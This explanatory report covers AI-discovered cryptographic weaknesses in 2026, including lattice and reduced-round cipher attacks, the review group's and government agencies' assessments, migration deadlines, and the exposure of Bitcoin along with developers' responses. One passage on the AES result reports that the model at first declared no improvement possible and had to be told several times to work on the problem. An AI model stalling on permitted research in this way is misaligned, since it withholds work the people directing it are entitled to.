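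The attack worried Green because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than the reviewers had. The HAWK attack is good evidence that other recent schemes contain flaws an expert could have found with more time, but it does little to show that a model could invent a new way to factor large numbers. A $100,000 search costs much less than replacing a flawed standard after companies have adopted it.

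### Ciphers with some of their rounds removed

Anthropic's other July result was about AES, a cipher that scrambles its input in repeated rounds. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin, and Mythos sped up the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800.

The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations. The attacker would also have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about a million billion years at a billion messages a second. Green called the result a modest improvement on work from 2013. He was not sure the speedup was real, because nobody can run the attack to check.

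This result also cost about $100,000. The model at first responded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something worth publishing. Once it started working on the problem, it took about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was correct.

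Anthropic had more confidence in an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, because it could test that one on random keys. The attack breaks 13 of LEA's 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published method needed 2⁸⁶ steps. The full cipher is unaffected. Mythos also broke six of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher.

If a model breaks a scheme completely, anyone can confirm it in an afternoon. But schemes usually start to weaken through partial advances, and checking one of these can take people longer than the model took to find it.

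### OpenAI's August theorem

The lattice result among OpenAI's ten from August differs in showing that a problem is hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the closest vector problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given point off the grid. The model proved that, under a standard assumption such as P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a grid point even roughly as close as the nearest one.

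"Roughly" here means within a factor that grows as some power of the number of dimensions. If the power were one quarter, for example, in 10,000 dimensions it would be hard to find even a grid point within ten times the distance of the nearest one.

OpenAI reasonably described the question as "related to post-quantum cryptography", but the theorem neither weakens any scheme nor proves one secure. Lattice encryption depends on the difficulty of finding much looser approximations, a problem most theorists believe is not NP-hard.

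The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but did not say how many others it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI published Lean proofs with the results.

### Anthropic's four lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One of them describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on problems of the same kind, so the paper was the first published AI result directly relevant to the new standards.

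Describing an ordinary lattice in 256 dimensions takes 256 rows of 256 numbers, or 65,536 in all. In a structured lattice of the type used in the standards, one row is enough, because you can get each later row by shifting the previous one a place to the right and moving its last number to the front with the sign changed. For example, the row 3, 1, 4, 2 is followed by −2, 3, 1, 4 and then −4, −2, 3, 1. This saves a lot of space and speeds up the arithmetic.

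The length of the row is called the degree, and the number of these blocks in a scheme is called the rank. Designers can make a scheme stronger by increasing either. ML-KEM always has a degree of 256, and its three versions, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, have ranks of 2, 3 and 4. The number in each name is the degree multiplied by the rank.

Anthropic's algorithm is faster than earlier ones when the degree becomes extremely large and the rank stays small. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a lattice of degree *n*, doubling the degree from 256 to 512 multiplies the attacker's work by 2²⁵⁶. If an attack takes *n*^(log *n*) steps, the same doubling multiplies the work by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. The new algorithm's running time grows in roughly the second way, which theorists call quasi-polynomial, although the exponent in the real formula is far bigger.

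### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA still stand

The exponent is bigger partly because it depends on the rank. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers that Anthropic had briefed, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The assessment explains that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing the rank while keeping the degree fixed. The algorithm scales well with degree but poorly with rank, so the stronger versions of the standards also resist it better.

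For now, even ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest and weakest versions of the two standards, are safe from this attack. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. The group concluded that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break either version, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The best earlier attacks need vastly less work, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

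An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). That understates the requirement, because even if every atom in the Earth had performed a trillion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total of about 2²⁶⁵ operations would not be enough.

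The next day, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for the moment, because they were more likely to expose data by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it. ML-DSA is less common, though some companies have started signing software with it.

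When asked whether the result broke the standards, Ryan answered "Not yet", and CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. Nobody knows whether the improvements will reduce the resources the attack needs at a degree of 256 or only at sizes that no one uses. A few hours before the papers came out, Aaronson wrote that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After reading the papers, he added in an update that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources that a higher rank requires. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the update.

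The new algorithm needs a quantum computer, and Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer. But CIRG mentions in a footnote that other recent work uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers. In the form OpenAI published, that method is no faster on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so these attacks are probably no closer to practical use.

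### Less confidence in one kind of lattice and more in the other

Anthropic said that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. The company had already tested whether the method threatened widely used systems and found that it did not. These statements are consistent because an attack that needs over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations does no harm today, but it shows that the extra structure gives a quantum attacker something to exploit.

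Cryptographers had known about this possibility for years, but according to Ryan, the most practical attacks on lattice systems essentially treat a structured lattice as if it were an ordinary one. As long as nobody could do better, it was reasonable to assume that the two were about equally hard to break. Anthropic's paper shows that structured lattices are easier to break when the degree is large enough.

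It also reports that the models found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind cryptography based on these lattices. CIRG took this as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers.

This failed search is more informative than most because the same research programme found something when it looked at structured lattices, which makes it less likely that the searcher simply wasn't good enough. How much it shows still depends on how much effort went into each case. CIRG asked AI laboratories to report which systems resisted attack, what they had tried and how much effort they had put into each, but its own statement doesn't give the cost or duration of Anthropic's work.

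Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He recalled asking people in 2022, when NIST was choosing its standards, "why dance on the ledge?", and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him. The usual answer is that unstructured schemes need larger keys. FrodoKEM, the best-known of them, has public keys of at least 9,600 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512. The difference would hardly affect a laptop opening a web page, but it matters more for a small device on a slow network or a company that handles billions of connections a day.

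### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic published a Lean formalisation of the four papers. Richard DeMillo, who has criticised exaggerated claims for computer-checked proof since the 1970s, wrote about it on 2 December in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). He warned that the Lean theorems could be formally correct without being equivalent to every claim in the papers, and linked to a document called "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Anyone relying on a particular claim therefore has to check that the Lean version covers it.

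DeMillo's second warning was that an algorithm that is faster on large enough inputs may still be useless for breaking codes. Lean can confirm a theorem about how the running time grows, but the conclusion that ML-KEM is safe in practice depends on CIRG's estimate of how much computation the attack needs. That estimate is a judgement by experts working with AI models, and a cleverer version of the attack could make it out of date. The margin is currently so large that even a huge error in the estimate would not change the conclusion.

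### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Anthropic shared drafts with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before it published. CIRG became public on 29 November, when Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that researchers had set it up to assess advances in codebreaking. The group also advises on how to disclose a break and notify the people affected. As of 29 November, no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

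CIRG lists 21 members, all serving in a personal capacity, including Green, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan. Some have a stake in the outcome. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That is a reason for others to check the group's conclusions, but most of the few people who can quickly assess an attack on lattices have built lattice-based systems themselves. The group's statement also predicted better attacks and asked for alternatives, so it was hardly a defence of the standards.

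CIRG's main recommendation was to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so an organisation that stayed with the old systems out of fear for the new ones would be worse off. The group also advised organisations to:

- choose the highest security level that each application can support
- combine schemes that rest on different mathematics
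- build systems in which a single scheme can be replaced quickly

It urged NIST and other standards bodies to approve more public-key systems of different designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. This variety helps only if the added schemes are secure, which is hard to ensure. HAWK, for example, was a candidate based on a different lattice problem from the existing standards, and an AI model broke it with a week's work.

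### The rumour that RSA had fallen

In the last weeks of November, many people online believed that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, the clues were vague posts by employees and claims by researchers that they had seen the findings.

In answers to questions on his blog, Aaronson said he was almost certain there was a secret. He had also heard rumours of more dangerous ones, which he called "venomous snakes and live Ebola", but he could neither confirm nor dismiss them. Hundreds of people attacked him on social media. One demanded that his university fire him for suggesting that ordinary computers could threaten cryptography. That critic believed only quantum computers could, which the July result on HAWK had already disproved.

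The first firm information came from the title of Anthropic's main paper. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone can check a guess at the original text by hashing it and comparing the two hashes, so Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Claude Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched. Specialists learned most of what they wanted to know from the title, which announced quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for certain lattices, including structured ones of low rank.

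On the same day, Nadim Kobeissi, creator of the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, announced he had a copy of the result. He called it "very significant" and said the discovery seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. He also said it did not concern RSA, a rumour he considered "silly to begin with". *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports both his post and the view of Yael Tauman Kalai, an MIT cryptographer and CIRG member, that the work would not threaten today's encryption.

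The published papers show that Kobeissi and Kalai were both right. A laboratory had made an important discovery about cryptography, mostly by machine, and cryptographers who had seen it were right to take it seriously. But the discovery was about the systems meant to replace RSA. Using it also requires a large quantum computer, and anyone who had one could already break RSA with much less computation using Shor's algorithm.

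Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no immediate danger. One benefit of the delay was that CIRG's assessment was ready on the day of publication. Without that assessment, the first public account of the paper might have come from people guessing what its title meant. Still, a one-line statement from Anthropic that the result did not affect RSA would not have helped an attacker, and it could have spared people a week of worry.

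The papers could not disprove the other rumours, because a laboratory that publishes one result may be withholding others. Aaronson said on 30 November that he had no specific information about imminent danger to current encryption. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use.

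## What the US and British governments concluded

On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat to encryption. But in a separate announcement that day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up replacing their encryption immediately. Neither the US nor the British government has described the discoveries that prompted the announcements.

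### The joint statement and the NSA's guidance

The NSA issued the joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates policy for the White House. The agencies said several AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin reported. The agencies added that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

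The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Their statement would still be true if a few governments could already use an attack against selected targets, or if every web browser had a flaw that nobody could exploit for five years.

The NSA addressed its separate announcement to the owners, operators and suppliers of "national security systems", which are mainly classified and military networks. It said that "frontier SI companies" had made the disclosures. SI stands for "super intelligence" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026), and US agencies now use it instead of "AI". The NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

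The two announcements are compatible because their audiences have different things to protect. The NSA wants some material to stay secret for 75 years, so an attack ten years away already matters to it. Most people's current card numbers will have expired before such an attack. Someone who read only one announcement could easily have come away relaxed or alarmed, depending on which one they read.

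Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, listed what the NSA wanted operators to do:

- make an inventory of the public-key algorithms they use
- modernise the systems that issue and check certificates
- decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update
- move secure connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects websites

An existing rule requires new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the guidance came out. The guidance is only advice for organizations such as banks and hospitals.

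### The methods the NSA wants removed

The NSA also told operators to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. It had not approved any of them for national security systems, so a network that used them was already breaking the rules. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit modulus, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum cryptography.

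The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the guidance as a strong hint that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These include X25519, so he may be on course to win his bet with Matthew Green. He thought that RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be adequate for a while, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were fine. Schneier had drawn a similar conclusion about the common curves.

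The guess is reasonable, but it relies on an old pattern. In 2015 the NSA dropped 256-bit curves from its approved list and kept 3,072-bit RSA, even though NIST rates the two as about equally strong. Cryptographers wondered then too whether the agency knew of an attack on elliptic curves, but nobody has published one since. The new evidence is that the NSA told people to look for these methods on the same day it revealed the discoveries. The discoveries might be about elliptic curves, or the NSA might have used the occasion to enforce an existing rule.

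### What the agencies left out

Sabin noted on 2 December that the NSA had not named the companies or the algorithms, or said whether the discoveries went beyond published work. Some of this information became public over the next four days.

| Question | What was public by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Which companies made the discoveries? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Were these the lattice results of 30 November? | No |
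| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No, according to both companies |
| When did the companies make them? | "In recent months"; they are withholding exact dates |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Not disclosed |
| Are those algorithms weaker or completely broken? | Not disclosed |
| Does an attacker need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |

In a statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. They wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

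Before that statement, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new attack on one of the problems behind today's encryption, which would be "fairly serious" if it worked efficiently on ordinary computers. They might instead have found a quantum attack that needs a smaller or less reliable machine, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors. He saw no public evidence favouring any of the three.

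The companies' statement makes the third very unlikely, because better error correction would be an advance in quantum computing, not a weakness in cryptography. The statement is consistent with either of the other two. Valsorda favoured an attack on ordinary computers, arguing that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without big progress in building quantum computers. The NSA's wording slightly supports his view, since the agency described the discoveries as a threat "alongside" quantum computing. But for a file that has to stay secret until 2100, a quantum attack that could run on a much smaller machine would already be a significant threat.

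ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that technology companies backed the government's call. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, seemed to go further. He wrote on X that his company had been in a briefing and that the news was "a big deal", and he warned about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". His naming both reveals little about the discoveries, because quantum computers threaten both and anyone urging a move to post-quantum cryptography would name them. Postlethwaite found the post's tone "slightly unhelpful" and noted that Prince had since moderated it.

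### Reports that went too far

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported online claims that RSA or elliptic curves were completely broken and that banks had days or weeks left. No official had said this. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. His article opened by attributing to the US government the view that AI models were "getting closer to cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life", but the sentence he quoted from the agencies is about "some cryptography currently in use".

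Otto wrongly presented the NSA's push as a response to Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out two days before the warning. Matishak and Martin were more careful, noting that several companies had made disclosures and that the NSA had left the lattice standards in its guidance unchanged. The NSA would hardly have told people to adopt ML-KEM faster if it had been worried about it.

Axios reversed one of the NSA's points. The agency had warned that *failing* to buy quantum-resistant equipment could leave lasting vulnerabilities and require costly replacements. Sabin's article attributed the danger to "buying systems with stronger safeguards". This was probably a slip, but a purchasing manager who followed it would have avoided the equipment the NSA wanted them to buy.

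Some of the reassurance also went beyond the evidence. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton told the Science Media Centre that, as he understood it, AI had found theoretical weaknesses with no practical use at present because of "cost and other technical reasons". That describes the lattice papers well, but nobody outside the secret discussions could know whether it was true of the other discoveries. Johnson thought the companies were suggesting that their technology was not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography, but they had said only that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

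On 5 December the White House promoted the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called for cooperation between AI companies and the government. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described this as an effort to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days. A US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food." This was accurate as far as anyone could tell, but a clear statement on 2 December that the lattice papers were a separate matter would have prevented much of the confusion without revealing anything sensitive.

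### The British assessment

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, dealt with the two sets of findings separately and was clearer about both.

The NCSC agreed with the independent cryptographers about the lattice papers. It saw no real threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported this, along with advice from Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, to keep to the existing timetable. The phrase "any realistic future computer" is bolder than the wording of the CIRG cryptographers, who expected better attacks soon.

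After the American warning, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Whitehouse spoke to journalists on 3 December. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he said the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, which had told the NCSC about it through classified channels.

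Whitehouse went further than the Americans. He said there was "no immediate threat", without their qualifier "and widespread". He also did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and thought it would remain "the domain of national security". People therefore did not need to worry about their bank accounts, but this was less reassuring for a defence ministry or a company with valuable secrets, since the people spying on them often work for governments.

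He also said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. The figure probably refers to key agreement, since few websites use post-quantum signatures yet. Many of those connections combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so recorded traffic would stay secret even if the curve turned out to be weak. However, an attacker who could forge a website's signature might still impersonate the site.

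### The deadlines

Neither government brought its main deadlines forward in December. Britain's NCSC had set its three deadlines in March 2025, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* observed that only the tone had changed. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave US federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for their most important systems. In a more detailed account than Otto's, Matishak and Martin reported a 2030 deadline only for key agreement in high-value assets and high-impact systems, whereas Otto described the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

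| Who | What they have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Buy only quantum-resistant products | From 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Replace key agreement | 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Replace signatures | 2031 |
| US agencies, everything else | Finish the migration | 2035 |
| British organisations | Find out what cryptography they use and make a plan | 2028 |
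| British organisations | Convert their highest-priority systems | 1 January 2031 |
| British organisations | Finish the migration | 2035 |

The two timetables are close. The main difference is that the American order binds government agencies, while the NCSC gives advice and cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. Whitehouse tried to make up for this by saying of the dates, "These aren't optional." He said the discovery should end the argument, used by some organisations, that the dates were optional because a large quantum computer might never arrive.

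Officials may have kept their dates unchanged because they thought nobody could go any faster, not because they expect no practical attack before 2030. Changing algorithms has historically taken ten years or more. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027, about three and a half years before the British date for priority systems. Part of the gap exists because an AI company mostly has to update servers and software, whereas a government also has radios, satellites and other equipment that it expected to use unchanged for decades.

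Both governments also want organisations to prepare in case the replacements fail one day. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, a post of 3 December, warned that cryptography was "developing more quickly than we are used to". NIST remained confident in its own standards but called it "prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate projections in light of what AI could now do.

### How far to trust an assessment based on secret evidence

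The lattice papers are public, so anyone with the training can check CIRG's conclusions about them and point out any wrong step. Outsiders can judge the governments' assessment of the other discoveries only by the reputation and behaviour of the people who made the assessment.

The NSA is competent to judge an attack, but it breaks codes as well as protecting them, and its record is mixed. In the 1970s it influenced the design of DES, the US encryption standard before AES, without explaining why, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. When cryptographers published a powerful new type of attack around 1990, DES resisted it unusually well because its designers had already known about the attack, which they had kept secret. But the NSA later promoted a random-number generator that became a NIST standard in 2006. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had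 planted a back door in the generator, and NIST withdrew the generator.

The NSA is moving classified American networks to ML-KEM, which would be an enormous risk if the agency knew of a weakness that another country might also find. This is evidence against the idea, which the second case might suggest, that the NSA wants people to use ML-KEM because it can break it.

The number of organisations that confirmed the discoveries shouldn't add much confidence, because the NCSC learned of them from the NSA, which learned of them from the laboratories. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that British experts had checked the work or trusted Americans who had. The most useful independent evidence is that two rival companies each found weaknesses, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

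The warning that a weakness exists is easier to believe than the reassurance that it poses "no immediate threat". The agencies told every rival intelligence service that the weakness was worth looking for, much as a rumour had prompted OpenAI to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem, and they would have had little reason to do this if they had found nothing. But officials would say roughly "no immediate threat" whether an attack was ten years or ten months away, because they would want the public to stay calm. The reassurance still has some value because Whitehouse gave it under his own name, and a successful attack in the near future would ruin his credibility.

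Postlethwaite pointed out that all three of his explanations would justify the same advice, to move to post-quantum cryptography. The secrecy matters more to organisations that cannot do this quickly. If they knew the problem was confined to elliptic curves, some could switch to 3,072-bit RSA in the meantime. If RSA was affected too, switching to it would waste time and money they needed for the move to post-quantum cryptography.

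## Why cryptocurrencies are more exposed than banks, and what their developers proposed

Cryptocurrencies rely on some of the methods that the NSA told operators of classified networks to remove in December. Nobody can order Bitcoin's users to replace them the way an agency can order its staff. Bitcoin also has no way to return money stolen with a forged signature, so a broken signature scheme would do more harm there than at a bank.

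### What a forged signature would do

Bitcoin's shared record lists amounts of money and the condition for spending each one, normally a signature made with a particular secret key. Owning a bitcoin means being able to make that signature. The network has no record of the owner's name and no way to check their identity.

If ECDSA failed, an attacker could sign a payment from someone else's wallet to himself, and the network would accept it. The wallet's owner would have no way to show that she hadn't signed it.

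A bank keeps its own record and can correct it. If someone forges a customer's approval for a $50,000 transfer, the bank can notice that the request is unusual, hold the payment, phone the customer and ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. None of these steps depends on the signature scheme. In October Roberts said that currencies like Bitcoin and Ethereum would be prime targets because most financial institutions could reverse a hacker's transactions, while a blockchain treats them as final.

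Users can override that rule, but only by agreeing to run different software. In 2016 most of Ethereum's users did so to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Those who objected kept the old record, which survives as a separate currency. Everyone knew which coins the thief had taken, but after thousands of thefts with forged signatures, users would first have to agree on which payments were forged.

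They might not notice the thefts. Roberts relayed an argument from the technology show TBPN that a huge robbery would probably destroy the value of the stolen coins, so a sensible attacker would commit several small ones. The victims would probably assume someone had hacked their computers.

Banks are more exposed than Bitcoin to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, since Bitcoin payments are already public. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from the research arm of the investment firm a16z crypto, calls for immediate post-quantum encryption because of these attacks, but warns that people overlook the costs and risks of migrating too early. That warning makes more sense for quantum hardware than for a mathematical discovery, which could come without notice.

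### Public keys that anyone can see

An attacker needs a public key, and Bitcoin does not always reveal one. Many early payments went directly to a public key, which remains visible on the blockchain. Later types of address mostly show only a hash of the key. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from its hash, so someone who could break the elliptic curve would have no key to attack.

To spend the coins, however, the owner has to publish the public key so the network can check the signature. The hash then no longer protects any coins left at the address or sent there later.

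| Where the coins are | What the public record shows | When a thief who could break the curve could take them |
|---|---|---|
| Early coins paid straight to a public key, and coins at "Taproot" addresses, introduced in 2021 | The public key | At any time |
| An address that has already signed a payment | The public key, from the earlier payment | At any time |
| An address that has never signed a payment | A hash of the public key | Only while a payment from it is waiting for confirmation |

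In *Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet*, Roberts (2026) counts around 6 million coins with visible public keys, worth about $290 billion at the time. They belong to Bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, and other early owners. Roughly 20 million bitcoins exist, so at most 14 million, or 70%, have only a hash of their public key visible. The true figure is probably lower, because active owners who reuse their addresses also have visible keys.

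A payment waits about ten minutes on average before the network adds it to the record. During that time, a fast enough thief could calculate the secret key and sign a rival payment with a higher fee. Google's hypothetical quantum computer, which would need 18 minutes to break a key, might sometimes finish in time. An attack that took a week would threaten only the keys that were already visible.

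### Drake's "bunker mode"

Justin Drake suggested that holders "calmly begin planning" for bunker mode. He works at the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, though Roberts called him a Bitcoin researcher. The day after OpenAI's October release, Drake predicted on X that AI would break elliptic-curve cryptography within months, possibly before quantum computers could.

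Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, described the plan. Holders would create wallets that had never signed a payment, move most of their money into them and leave it there. The largest custodians, companies that keep coins for other people, would go first. Anyone who had to spend from a bunker wallet would empty it. For example, someone with 10 bitcoins who wanted to spend 1 would send 1 to the seller and 9 to a new address, ideally in the same block, a batch of payments that the network confirms together. The payment would reveal the old wallet's public key, but the wallet would no longer hold any coins.

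As Wise observed, this is mostly old advice. In 2008, Nakamoto recommended using a new key pair for every payment to protect privacy. The main advantage in an emergency is that each holder can follow the advice without waiting for others to agree. But it is only a temporary measure, and Drake admitted that leaving the bunker safely would require new cryptography that Bitcoin didn't yet have.

Drake also expected the first attackers to go for easy targets such as Nakamoto's wallets, which would protect smaller investors for a while. That assumes the thief doesn't mind being noticed. The careful thief TBPN described would leave Nakamoto's coins alone because so many people watch them.

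Vitalik Buterin replied that he wanted people to take the danger seriously and rely less on cryptography that might be vulnerable to AI, but he did not recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds to new wallets today".

On 3 December Drake said that AI had found a better way to attack elliptic curves with ordinary computers, according to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another site's report. He guessed that the strength of Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, might have fallen from 128 bits to about 85. At 85 bits, finding a secret key would take about 2⁸⁵ steps. A computer doing a trillion steps a second would need 1.2 million years, but a million such computers would need little more than a year.

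An attack that expensive would make sense only against very large sums, so Drake said holders with less than $10 million did not need to act. He advised custodians to move their coins over 8 to 12 weeks and the exchange Binance to empty two addresses with visible keys "ASAP". He called his numbers "speculative best guesses". Jonas Nick, a cryptographer who works on Bitcoin, described the evidence that 256-bit curves were broken as "very thin".

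Four days later *The New York Times* reported that the weakness Anthropic and OpenAI had found does involve elliptic curves. One of its sources said only a weaker version appeared to be exposed. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) summarised the report and added that no laboratory or agency had said Bitcoin's curve was affected. Drake therefore seems to have been right about the type of cryptography, but his figure for Bitcoin was still a guess.

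Drake has a stake in the comparison between Ethereum and Bitcoin. In Bankless' *Ethereum's Quantum Strategy with Justin Drake* (2026), a podcast from March, he described post-quantum security as an opportunity for Ethereum to stand out from competitors like Bitcoin. His December warning did little to promote Ethereum, though, since he said two other curves it uses were more exposed than Bitcoin's.

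Stone thought that fake offers to "migrate" coins were a bigger risk to ordinary holders than the weakness itself. A frightened owner who types a secret key into a fraudulent website loses the money even if no one can break the curve.

### Qureshi's backup signatures

Haseeb Qureshi's "Against Cryptographic Doomerism", which estimated a 95% chance that all was well, appeared within days of Drake's October post. Qureshi wanted blockchains to be able to change quickly and, for now, to put speed ahead of "decentralized purity", in Roberts's paraphrase. He also called for an update requiring a backup signature system. Roberts wrote that it would leave "a clunky copy of everyone's transactions", from which a blockchain could recover after an attack. He did not know whether it would work.

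Such a backup could require owners to sign every payment twice, once with ECDSA and once with a bulkier hash-based scheme. To save time, the network would normally check only the first signature and store the second. If ECDSA failed, users could check the stored signatures and discard any payment without a valid one.

This would identify which payments were forgeries. But it would help only owners who had registered a second key before the failure, and a seller who had already shipped goods in return for a stolen coin would lose the payment. Someone would also have to decide how far back to reverse payments.

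Drake's plan needs no collective decision but protects only the people who follow it. Qureshi's could protect nearly all active users, but they would first have to agree on an upgrade, which Bitcoin's users find very hard. According to Roberts, Bitcoin's software has had only a handful of significant updates, each after months or years of infighting.

### The plan for Bitcoin

The December warnings sped up the developers' work. On 3 December nine developers announced that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority and promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, 2026). They knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. They signed as individuals, so Roberts was wrong to attribute the announcement to Bitcoin Core, the project that maintains the most widely used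 Bitcoin software.

On 7 December the same nine developers and a tenth published an outline, *Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a new kind of address for which a wallet prepares several methods of spending the coins, hashes each one and combines the hashes into a single hash. Only that hash goes into the public record. When the owner spends the coins, the wallet reveals only the method it is using.

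One method uses SHRINCS, a signature scheme that relies only on a standard hash function. Bitcoin already uses hashes throughout, so the scheme requires little new trust. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson told Blockworks that "the point of hash functions" is that they have no structure, which leaves an AI mathematician no obvious pattern to exploit. His company sells hash-based technology, and nobody has proved that hashes have no hidden pattern, but the NSA and CIRG also treat elliptic curves as the weaker foundation in their advice.

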